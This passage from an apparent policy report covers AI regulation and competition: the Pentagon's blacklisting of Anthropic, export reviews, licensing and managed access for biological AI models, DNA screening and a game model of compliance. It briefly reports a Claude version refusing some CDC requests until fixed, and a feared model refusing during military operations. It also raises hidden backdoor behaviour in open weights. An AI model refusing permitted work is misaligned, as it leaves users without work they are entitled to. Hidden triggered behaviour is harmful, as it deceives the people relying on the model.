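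The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth then formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

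The government argues on security grounds that a military can't depend on a supplier that reserves a say over lawful operations. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its terms on the department's systems, but a model can refuse a task because of its training. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until the company fixed the problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the district court gave too little weight to this uncertainty.

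That court nevertheless ruled for Anthropic on August 27. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticizing the government. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and its lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin also noted that the department kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, which would be odd if officials feared sabotage.

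Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model would shut down during a military operation. The designations rest on separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, so one could be blocked while the other stayed in force. The designation that was upheld concerns the use of Claude by the department or its contractors in the department's information systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

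The important difference for competition is between the department refusing to buy from Anthropic and telling others not to. Lin agreed that the department may choose any supplier it likes. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and those suppliers could expect to win the work. Losing work this way is an ordinary result of disagreeing with a customer. But a ban covering contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic would have cost it sales in markets unrelated to defense, and the security argument doesn't support such a ban. Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars.

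The D.C. Circuit's ruling matters to other suppliers too. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and says it leaves contractors less certain about what makes them a risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

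This history makes the export restriction of June 2026 hard to interpret. An official told Axios that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was unclear whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to crush a company they disliked. The limits on OpenAI's launch two weeks later suggest that dislike of Anthropic was not the only reason. But OpenAI negotiated a delay while Anthropic received an order, and no published standard explains the difference. Anthropic had declined officials' request to hold back its models, so they may have treated it more harshly because they saw greater urgency or wanted to punish it for refusing.

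### Trusted partners and official warnings

Under the June order, the government also helps select the "trusted partners", the customers that get a powerful model before the public. Such a list makes sense for security, because companies that defend power grids or banks need time to repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. The list has to be short, since a model with thousands of users is much harder to keep from attackers.

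De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, writes that roughly 100 organizations have access, with no published criteria for joining them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability and expects it to exclude smaller firms and researchers. Just Security reports that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach the relevant agencies early to improve their chances. This is easier for a large company than for a small security firm, which may not know whom to call. Because early access has no time limit, the advantage could continue indefinitely.

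Companies' public silence about the review is poor evidence that they consider it fair, because they have reason not to complain. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) cites a Politico report that industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers because they feared that they too would end up under export controls. One adviser to frontier laboratories described them as "walking on eggshells".

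Officials can favor some firms without restricting any. In July 2026 Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal for entity-based regulation, started a dispute with an argument about official warnings against Chinese open-weight models. A model remains legal to use after a warning, but a bank or a defense contractor may treat the warning as a ban. The security concern is reasonable, because nobody can yet inspect a model's weights and rule out hidden behavior, such as writing insecure code in certain circumstances. The more familiar fear, that data will flow to China, applies mainly to services run by Chinese companies, much less to weights that an American firm runs on its own computers.

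Such warnings would also help American developers that lose sales to free Chinese models. OpenAI asked the government in March 2025 to consider bans on models produced in China. A warning would be hard to dismiss as favoritism if it named a defect others could test for and if officials would also warn about an American model with the same defect. A warning based only on the developer's location would be much easier to dismiss, and startups that build on the cheapest models would bear most of the cost.

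### Which safeguards would help

Published criteria would do the most to limit officials' discretion. Besides a public screen for models, De Mooy wants officials to state what evidence they need to put a model under review and how an organization can qualify for early access. American export rules already work this way for encryption, where companies could tell from published key lengths whether they were covered. Criteria would also let outsiders check whether the government had treated two similar models alike. They would do less to prevent capture, since the best-informed companies would still have the most influence over the criteria. Publishing a draft for comment would at least let smaller firms object.

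A deadline stops officials from blocking a model by never deciding on it. De Mooy proposes that a model be allowed to go ahead when the deadline passes, unless the government names a legal power to restrict it and gives reasons. She also wants yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided. This would expose a pattern of quick reviews for one company and slow ones for another. However, a deadline does not stop officials from acting against a model after its release, as happened with Fable.

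Judicial review can correct an abuse, but usually too late to save a product launch. Anthropic waited 177 days from Hegseth's formal determination on March 3 to Judge Lin's final ruling. A preliminary order in the same case took 23 days, longer than the whole restriction on Fable. Judges also hesitate to intervene when national security is at stake. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a war, according to MeriTalk. Similar financial harm might put a startup out of business. Courts would protect small firms better if the law required a hearing within days and written reasons from the start.

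Independent evaluators make it harder for officials to invent a danger or for a company to hide one. But if the company chooses and pays its evaluator, it may capture the auditor instead of the regulator. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. They assigned environmental auditors to industrial plants at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work. These auditors falsely reported that plants met the pollution limit far less often than auditors whom the plants had hired, and the plants they audited polluted less. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act relied on oversight by officials instead. According to DLA Piper's *US Federal*, the government's model-testing center could order extra audits, and evaluators would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. Random assignment would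 be a useful addition, but there may not be enough qualified evaluators.

Since the 1960s the U.S. Supreme Court has held that antitrust law allows companies to lobby for a law even if they aim to hurt competitors. Companies have less protection when they write a private standard. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), a maker of steel electrical conduit had filled a standards meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic conduit, and the Court let the antitrust claim proceed. Leading AI laboratories that agreed on a common safety limit could face a similar claim if they chose the limit to exclude a rival.

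Antitrust enforcers are also poorly placed to restrain the White House. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps run the president's AI task force, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's removal of one of the agency's commissioners, according to PYMNTS. Private companies and state attorneys general can still bring antitrust suits, but those suits would apply to agreements among laboratories, not to an official's decision to favor one of them.

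## Licensing biological models and the laboratories that use them

Most developers of biological models are university research groups. They might struggle to pay for a license and could not pay for a lawsuit, whereas Anthropic could afford to fight the government in two courts. Biological models are also much cheaper than frontier models, and many are free to download, so a license would affect competition among their developers differently.

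### What biological models do and who makes them

ESM3 is a protein model made by the company EvolutionaryScale. A user enters what is known about a protein, such as part of its sequence, its shape or its function, and the model fills in the rest, so a scientist can compare thousands of variants on a computer before making any of them (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*). Researchers used ESM3 to design a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*).

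Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute, was trained on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. It can predict the effects of mutations and generate long stretches of new DNA. Researchers have used Evo 2 and its predecessor to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked.

The AI abilities that help scientists develop vaccines could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous, but experts disagree about how much. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen that worked in the laboratory. They review a randomized study of 153 people in which mid-2025 chatbots did not significantly help novices complete laboratory tasks. However, another study found that on tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Peppin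 et al. (2025) think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. Qureshi and colleagues reply that making several steps of an attack easier can matter even if no single tool is decisive. If laboratory work remains the main barrier, controls on laboratories and materials may do more good than controls on models.

The best census of these models is Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which lists 1,196 models released since September 2024, including some general-purpose ones. Universities made the vast majority, though companies are more prominent among the 72 models that Epoch considers notable. Most of the models come from the United States and China. The list omits most of the models that drug companies build for their own use, because the companies seldom publish them.

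The models are cheap to train by the standards of frontier AI. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. For the models whose training computation Epoch AI could estimate, the total ranged from 10¹⁷ operations, or roughly a day on one chip, to 10²⁴, which would cost in the high millions of dollars. At the $1.44 an hour that Kapoor and Narayanan found for renting a chip in 2023, the cheapest of these models would cost about $35 to train. Evo 2, which has 40 billion parameters and was trained on nine trillion letters of DNA, is near the top of the range, at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations by the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND*.

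Developers have released the weights of about 23% of the models, the code to run 58% and the training data for 46%. Only 3.8% are closed, meaning that users can access them solely through the developer's online service, or API. Anyone can download the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, for academic research, but the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through an API with safety filters.

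Epoch AI found documented safeguards against misuse for only 3.2% of the models, and over half of those were frontier language models. Only 2.5% had a documented risk assessment. Some of the others may not need one, since a model that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein is of little use to a terrorist.

RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify the models that do need a license. They found about 1,100 biological AI tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* lists 13 of the 57 as "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 as "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. Chan and colleagues report that 8 of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Openness did not correlate with danger, so developers don't seem to have been holding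 back the riskier tools. A license introduced now could restrict the other five Red tools and future ones, but it could not recall the eight that are already open source.

### Why a license for frontier models fits badly

The usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 46 times the computation used to train Evo 2. Even the 10²⁵ threshold that Anthropic wants would not cover it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general one, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers of models above it had to report to the government but didn't need permission. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

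The lower threshold would have covered Evo 2 and the largest ESM3, but it was still a poor guide to danger. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* calls it an open question whether computation is a good proxy for the risk of such tools. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of good data holds the field back more than a shortage of computation. The examples in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) suggest that a computation threshold might even rank models in the wrong order. The paper's high-risk example is a model trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked against new laboratory results. Such a model could be quite small. The paper rates a large general model trained on sequences from across life as low risk if nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory.

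The number of applicants would also be a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms at the frontier of general-purpose AI, whereas Epoch AI's list implies hundreds of new biological models a year. About one in five is an existing model trained further for a particular task, and 58 descend from a single family, ESM-2. If each adaptation needed its own license, a doctoral student who adjusted ESM-2 for a thesis would have to apply. But if the original license covered every adaptation, someone could add dangerous abilities to a licensed model without telling anyone.

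Many of these developers have almost no money for compliance. In the earlier entry model, a $1 million license for a model costing $1 million reduced the number of developers the market could support from nine to six. That calculation assumed that developers sell something. A university group that gives its model away has no revenue to cover the fee, so it would have to rely on a grant or stop releasing models.

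The conditions that a regulator might attach to a frontier license don't transfer well to biological models either. A chatbot can refuse a dangerous request because the user states it in words. Chan and colleagues point out that a model of DNA or proteins processes sequences without any information about the user's intent, so it has no basis for refusing. The developer has to rely on controls outside the model, such as checking users' identities, and loses those controls once the weights are public.

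Europe's AI Act runs into these difficulties. It doesn't license general-purpose models, but it requires providers of the riskiest ones to assess and reduce the dangers, including biological ones. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that ESM3 nevertheless escapes meaningful regulation. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, and they explain "language" in terms of human text and speech. A protein model doesn't qualify, however many tasks it can do within biology. The Commission can designate a model below the automatic threshold of 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk, and the Act lists biological sequences among the factors to consider, but the model must first count as general-purpose.

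Removing the word "language" from the guidelines would still exempt the smallest version of ESM3, which is downloadable, though it might cover the versions that EvolutionaryScale keeps behind an API. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, so the approximation *C* ≈ 6*ND* puts its training computation at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, well below the 10²³ in the guidelines. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴, but that figure probably belongs to the largest version. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research, which suits many university groups.

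The main American measures have a similar gap, since the June 2026 order tests only for hacking ability and the FRONTIER Act's definition leaves out most biological models. In 2025, when Britain had no law on the development of frontier AI, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible regulator for it and separate defensive measures against the risks of biological design tools. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, so they do not cover a laboratory that builds a protein model for its own research. But China's 2021 Biosecurity Law covers the research itself. Only organizations established in China may carry out high- or medium-risk biotechnology work, and they must get approval for it or register it. This directly favors domestic institutions, which a rule about models would not necessarily do.

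The boundary between general-purpose and specialized biological models is also becoming less clear. Chan and colleagues note that Claude, a general-purpose model, has designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests. A frontier license would cover Claude when it designs proteins but exempt a specialized model that designs them better.

### Licensing the user

An alternative is managed access, in which a developer lets only vetted people use a risky model. Carter and Butchello wrote the most detailed plan for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organization. The plan sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level. At the second level, users must show who they are and that they belong to a legitimate institution or group. At the third, they also need a reason to use the tool, and at the fourth, they need a specific project that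 requires it. If the developer offers a tool through an API and monitors its use, the requirements of the level below apply, so anyone could use a second-level tool that way.

The checks become more expensive at each level. For the second level, a developer might confirm a user's email address and affiliation. For the third, it might hold a video call or inspect an identity card, and look for publications or other signs that the person is a scientist. For the fourth, it would examine grant documents and contact a colleague who knows about the project. The plan is voluntary, but a government could turn it into a user license by making the checks compulsory.

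Managed access restricts who can use a model, but it can also make the model easier to use. Running a downloaded model takes computing equipment and some programming skill, while an API runs it for the user. A biologist at a small college might therefore find a well-run API easier to use than open weights. But somebody has to pay for the API. The small organizations that Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about hosting and legal fees, and university groups with high staff turnover may be unable to keep vetting users for years. People at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and procedures to provide managed access.

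A shared platform would reduce the time spent vetting scientists. If 1,000 scientists each want to use 13 tools from different developers and each check takes an hour, the developers would spend 13,000 hours on vetting, while a platform that checked each scientist once would spend 1,000. This saving would also give the platform power over the market, because a developer it turned away would have to do its own vetting. Some interviewees said that foreign scientists might be reluctant to join a platform run by the US government, and one said that scientists might fear funding cuts or intimidation if officials knew what they were studying.

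The criteria for deciding who is a legitimate user can also distort competition among laboratories. An institutional email address and a list of publications are easy to check, but Carter and Butchello acknowledge that such measures are biased against new and poorly funded organizations, particularly in the Global South. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines, faces this problem with an AI system it is building to prepare for pandemics. CEPI wants clear, objective criteria written in advance so that responsible users anywhere can get access, and it discussed such criteria at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. Fixed criteria are fairer than a developer's intuition, but they make it harder to admit a competent scientist with an unusual background.

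Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, propose three tiers of identity checks, modeled on the rules that make banks verify their customers. They favor checking people over filtering a model's output because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, so filters will miss some dangerous designs. The checks would add another fixed cost, which would be heaviest for small developers.

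Frontier laboratories already vet some of their biology users. OpenAI's August 2025 safety report on GPT-5 describes a program that gives approved life-science customers a less restricted version of the model after the company considers their purpose and their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025 and can exempt vetted customers with legitimate work. Epoch AI's list, which includes 2026 models such as Claude Opus 4.6, shows access restrictions on 62% of the frontier language models that have safeguards. These are private decisions, so a scientist rejected by one company can try another, but a rejection under a compulsory user license might apply everywhere.

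Vetting by frontier laboratories could also limit the misuse of specialized tools. Many of these tools are hard to use because a person has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs and interpret its results. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes the leading laboratories, warns that AI agents may do this for the user. If an amateur needs a capable agent to operate a free protein model, the agent's maker can still refuse to help. But this safeguard works only while the best agents are closed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the most cautious model refused almost all dangerous biological questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. It also estimated that closed models were only about four months ahead in capability. Strict vetting also gives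 honest biologists whose questions set off the filters a reason to switch to open models, so the closed laboratories lose some customers.

### Controlling the training data

Because good data is scarce, a government could instead restrict the data that gives a model dangerous abilities. A *Science* article on biological data governance argues for this, and *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a summary by a University of Virginia researcher, presents it as a complement to managed access. The restrictions would have little effect on most developers, since the most widely used datasets describe ordinary proteins and drug molecules. The burden would fall on the few groups that model pathogens. Many of them already accept some control, because GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences used for 38 of the models on Epoch's list, requires users to register and agree to its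 terms.

Controls on data would have to come before publication. A frontier AI company can publish its code and even its data without giving away the model, because few others can afford to train it. Carter and Butchello note that this protection works only if the computation is prohibitively expensive. A biological model may cost less than a laptop to train, so publishing its code and data is nearly the same as publishing its weights.

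Some developers already leave dangerous data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses known to infect humans, and those of the open ESM3 model removed certain viral and pathogen-related sequences. Chan and colleagues review studies in which researchers recovered part of the missing ability from both models, and conclude that filtering is not enough by itself. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, suggests that restricting viral data might accomplish little if a model can learn what matters about human viruses from distantly related organisms. The case for data controls depends heavily on how far this kind of learning goes, which nobody has settled.

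Restrictions on old data would also favor whoever already has a copy. A company that downloaded a dataset in 2024 could keep training with it, while a group founded in 2027 would have to apply for access. Restrictions on new and unusually dangerous data avoid this because only the laboratory that produced the data has a copy. That laboratory would gain some market power, which a funder could limit by requiring it to share the data with vetted users on equal terms.

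### Screening DNA orders

A biological design on a computer can cause harm only once someone makes it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialized companies, many of which check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. This screening applies to every design, whichever model produced it and whether or not that model was licensed. It also leaves model developers free to publish. A RAND report of August 2026 combines the approaches in nine measures, which include protecting biological tools and datasets and disrupting access to the materials needed for a weapon, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

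A company that screens DNA orders is at a disadvantage if its competitors don't, because it pays for software and experts, delays some orders and loses customers who dislike questions. A 2024 framework from the White House science office addressed this by telling institutions with federal research money to order only from companies that screen. Screening then wins a company business from universities. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain issued voluntary guidance in October 2024, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening compulsory. American law controls some synthetic DNA directly through its rules on dangerous pathogens, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal article from April 2026, explains that for viruses these rules cover only whole genomes.

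Screening has a technical weakness because it has relied on similarity to known dangers. Chan and colleagues describe research showing that AI-designed proteins could differ enough from known ones to escape the software then in use. The researchers warned the suppliers before publishing, and updated software caught far more of the designs. Chan and colleagues expect new designs to keep evading screening and the software to keep being updated in response. They want screening to check a sequence's function as well as its similarity to known dangers, and to be built into the benchtop machines that laboratories use to make their own DNA. Small DNA suppliers would find frequent updates harder to afford than large ones, unless a public body provided the software.

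Software could also check a design before anyone orders the DNA. *BioFirewall* (Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) presents a free program that reviews plans for editing the human genome and allows, flags or refuses them. In the paper's tests, a classifier for dangerous sequences caught 72% of harmless stand-ins for them, but the sample was small, and the true rate could be anywhere from 43% to 89%. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 1.1% of safe sequences, and someone would have to review each one. A company with biosafety staff could handle that work more easily than a university group could.

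### The Select Agent program

The closest precedent with measured effects is the US Select Agent program, which licenses laboratories to work with listed pathogens and toxins. It began after a man with ties to a white supremacist group pretended to run a laboratory and ordered plague bacteria by mail in 1995. No law stopped him from having the bacteria, and he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse, who helped design the first rules as an official at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, recounts this history in *Pathogen Security* (2015). Those rules, in force from 1997, covered only laboratories that shipped or received the agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the rules to everyone who possessed the agents.

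A laboratory must register, and the government can inspect it. Everyone with access needs a legitimate reason and must pass a security check by the Attorney General. The law excludes several groups, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens, other than permanent residents, of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The laboratory also needs plans for safety, security and emergencies, and the program must approve transfers of an agent to another laboratory. Since 2012, laboratories that hold any of the 13 most dangerous agents have had to meet further requirements, such as three physical barriers, an intruder alarm and continuing assessment of staff. At the end of 2012 the program covered over 400 facilities and 13,171 people.

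Scientists complained mostly about money and time. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, about 40% of researchers in the program said they had paid for security upgrades out of research funds, and over 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Some well-known scientists announced they would leave the field. Laboratories reportedly destroyed their collections of microbes to avoid registering, though Morse cautions that nobody knows how many, or whether the collections would have survived anyway.

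Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effects in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002, and used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the program, as a control. Morse gives their figures for papers per million dollars of research funding, and the last column of this table is calculated from those figures.

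| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not in the program) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism*, a university announcement of the study, describes a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of research. But the cost of research on *Klebsiella*, which the rules did not cover, rose too. Relative to *Klebsiella*, the cost per paper rose about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Even these figures probably overstate the effect of the rules, because the study did not account for the kind of research that scientists were doing. Funding for biodefense grew enormously after 2001, and some of it probably went to work that produces fewer papers per dollar,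 such as animal experiments in high-containment laboratories.

Surprisingly, the costly license did not concentrate the field in a few institutions. The number of papers increased, new scientists entered the field, and research spread to more institutions, although many of the newcomers did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Scientists whom Dias and colleagues interviewed said their partnerships had survived but sending samples, especially abroad, had become slower and more tedious. The most likely reason the field did not concentrate is that the government funded growth while raising costs. In the entry model, too, a large enough rise in demand can outweigh a rise in fixed costs. A license for biological models that came without new research money could have a very different result.

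Later evidence doesn't settle how much the program burdens research. *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*, a 2012 article on the highest-containment laboratories, notes that some government agencies add stricter rules, so not every delay comes from the program. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators agreed that the agents should be regulated, and they considered the security check the most effective part of the rules. Many still feared that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

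It is even harder to say whether the program prevented attacks. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and accidental releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Only one of 3,412 shipments was confirmed lost, and the FBI concluded that a shipping facility had destroyed the package. Nobody has comparable figures from before the program. Vetting an institution also gives limited protection against its staff. Investigators traced the anthrax in the 2001 letters to a federal laboratory, which would easily have qualified for a license.

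A similar program for AI would license work with a short list of dangerous models, perhaps those that RAND rates Red, and exempt the other thousand. The original program shows why the list should be short. Until 2012 it applied the same controls to every listed agent, and an advisory board found that this made legitimate work on the less dangerous agents needlessly difficult. Enforcement would be harder for AI because anyone with a copy of a model's weights can send it abroad in minutes, whereas an inspector can visit the freezer where a virus is kept.

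### Who would gain

If governments licensed the release of biological models, the main winners would probably be companies that keep their models closed and already employ compliance staff. EvolutionaryScale has an API with safety filters, so it could meet conditions that a university group publishing weights could not. Large drug companies might gain even more. They never release the models they build for their own scientists, so they would not need a license, but the small biotechnology firms that compete with them would have fewer free models to use. Extending the license to internal use would remove this advantage, but the regulator would then need to know what every drug company was training.

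User licenses would favor well-known universities and national laboratories, whose scientists pass identity checks easily. The size of this advantage depends on which tools the license covers. If it covered only a dozen dangerous tools, it would affect a small community, much of which already works under the Select Agent rules and could use the same approval. Checking the users of every protein model would shut out students, startups and scientists in poorer countries while adding very little security.

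Countries that don't require a license for academic releases would attract some of the work. About 29% of the models whose developers Epoch AI knows came from organizations in more than one country. If one country required a license, such a team could publish from a partner's university elsewhere without anyone moving. Zakaria (2026) finds in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that the 57 leading tools come from 24 countries, so a license requirement in the United States or Europe alone would leave many alternatives.

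Screening DNA orders would affect competition among model developers least, because it costs them nothing and treats open and closed models alike. It would favor large DNA suppliers over small ones, but free screening software could offset much of that. Screening can't catch every dangerous design, so there is still a case for restricting the few models that would help most with an attack. A government that restricted these models could limit the harm to universities by paying for a shared platform and the vetting of its users, as the US government paid for the growth of biodefense research after 2001.

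## Why firms comply with a license or evade it

A company that trains a model in secret, or splits its work to stay below the licensing threshold, avoids the expense and delay of getting a license and can reach customers before a rival that waited for approval. Whether a firm complies therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms each choose whether to comply with a license or evade it. If both comply, each earns 3, in units of $100 million. If both evade, each earns 2, because careless releases cause accidents and drive customers away. If only one evades, it gets to market first and earns 4, while the other earns 0. The table shows what one firm earns.

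| | Its rival complies | Its rival evades |
|---|---|---|
| It complies | 3 | 0 |
| It evades | 4 | 2 |

Without a penalty, a firm earns more by evading, whatever its rival does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival complies, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival evades. Both firms therefore evade and earn 2 each, although each would earn 3 if both complied. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it gives a firm a legitimate reason to want a license that binds the firm itself.

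If the regulator catches an evader with probability *p* and imposes a penalty *S*, evading costs *pS* on average. Against a rival that complies, an evader earns 4 − *pS*, which is less than the 3 it would earn by complying once *pS* exceeds 1. Against a rival that evades, it earns 2 − *pS*, which is less than the 0 it would earn by complying once *pS* exceeds 2. Both firms therefore evade when *pS* is below 1 and comply when it is above 2. Between 1 and 2, each firm complies only if it expects the other to. With a penalty of 10, or $1 billion, the regulator must catch more than 10% of evaders to make compliance possible and more than 20% to make it certain.

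Between those two detection rates, the outcome depends on whether each firm trusts the other to comply. If a firm thinks its rival will comply with probability *q*, it expects 3*q* from complying and 2 + 2*q* − *pS* from evading, so it complies when *q* > 2 − *pS*. It must therefore be more than 80% sure of its rival's compliance when the detection rate is 12%, but only more than 20% sure when the rate is 18%.

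Trust is harder to sustain among many firms. Suppose the detection rate is 15% and a single evader would ruin the market for every firm that complied. A firm will then comply only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all its rivals will. With four rivals deciding independently, each must be about 84% likely to comply for the chance to be that high.

### Inspections and fines

For a firm that cares only about average earnings, a 20% chance of losing 10 is as bad as a 2% chance of losing 100. Large fines cost the government almost nothing, but inspections require engineers who understand training runs. On this calculation, a few inspections backed by enormous fines seem best.

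However, an evader worth only 5 can't pay a penalty of 10, however large the official fine, so the detection rates needed to deter evasion in the example double to 20% and 40%. Legal maximums also limit penalties. If a lead over rivals is worth $2 million a day, the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day deters evasion only when the chance of paying it is above 20%. If the lead is worth more than $10 million a day, the fine doesn't deter evasion even when detection is certain. The bill's prison terms for willful violations would then matter more than its fines, because managers can't pass a prison sentence on to shareholders as they can a fine.

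Inspections can also build trust between firms, which fines alone can't do. A laboratory has more reason to comply when it learns that a rival has passed an inspection. A regulator with a limited budget would therefore benefit from publishing at least a summary of the results.

How easily a regulator can detect evasion depends on the activity. Nobody can hide the public launch of a chatbot, so *p* is close to 1 and a modest penalty is enough to deter evasion. This helps explain why a voluntary review can work as a de facto license for launches. OpenAI's restricted launch after the action against Anthropic is consistent with that explanation. A university group that posts a biological model under its own name is just as easy to detect. A company that uses an unlicensed model only for its own research is much harder to catch, so a license with few inspections would mostly deter firms and scientists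 who publish.

Inspections are also difficult to keep up. If every firm complies, inspections look like a waste of money, but cutting them encourages evasion. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026) models the relationship between drug firms and the FDA as a game of this kind and adds public scrutiny as a separate source of pressure. In AI, employees who report violations could provide some of that scrutiny at little cost to the government.

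### Paying auditors to find violations

Governments could leave the inspections to private auditors, but the auditors need an incentive to inspect thoroughly. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2023) compares two ways of paying them. Under "bounty incentives", the government pays auditors only when they catch unsafe behavior, while under "vigilant incentives" it pays them unless they miss unsafe behavior. The paper finds that vigilant incentives can support a healthy market for auditors, but bounties make the market unstable.

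Suppose auditors are paid only a bounty for each violation they find, and a thorough audit costs them $1 million and always finds a violation if there is one. If one laboratory in ten is violating its license, the bounty must be at least $10 million for auditors to break even. If audits then reduce violations to one laboratory in a hundred, the bounty must rise to at least $100 million. If it stayed at $10 million, auditors would leave the market and violations would return. A regular fee keeps auditors in business even when every laboratory complies.

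Vigilant incentives work only if someone can discover what the auditor missed. The FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke a verification organization's license is a similar incentive, but if a mistake becomes known only through an accident, the penalty comes too late to help the victims. The government would do better to repeat a sample of audits itself, as the researchers did in the Gujarat pollution experiment. Bova and colleagues conclude that the government must keep watching the market, and that very generous payments can lead to overregulation unless the danger to outsiders is large.

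### What makes cooperation likelier

The payoffs can change. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate: high trust, shared upside, shared downside, low exposure and low advantage. Trust is the probability *q* in the game, and the other four conditions correspond to the four payoffs.

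Firms may comply once *pS* exceeds the gain from being the only evader, 4 − 3 = 1. This gain shrinks if the lone evader earns less or if firms earn more when everyone complies. If the lone evader earned 3.5 instead of 4, firms might comply at any detection rate above 5%.

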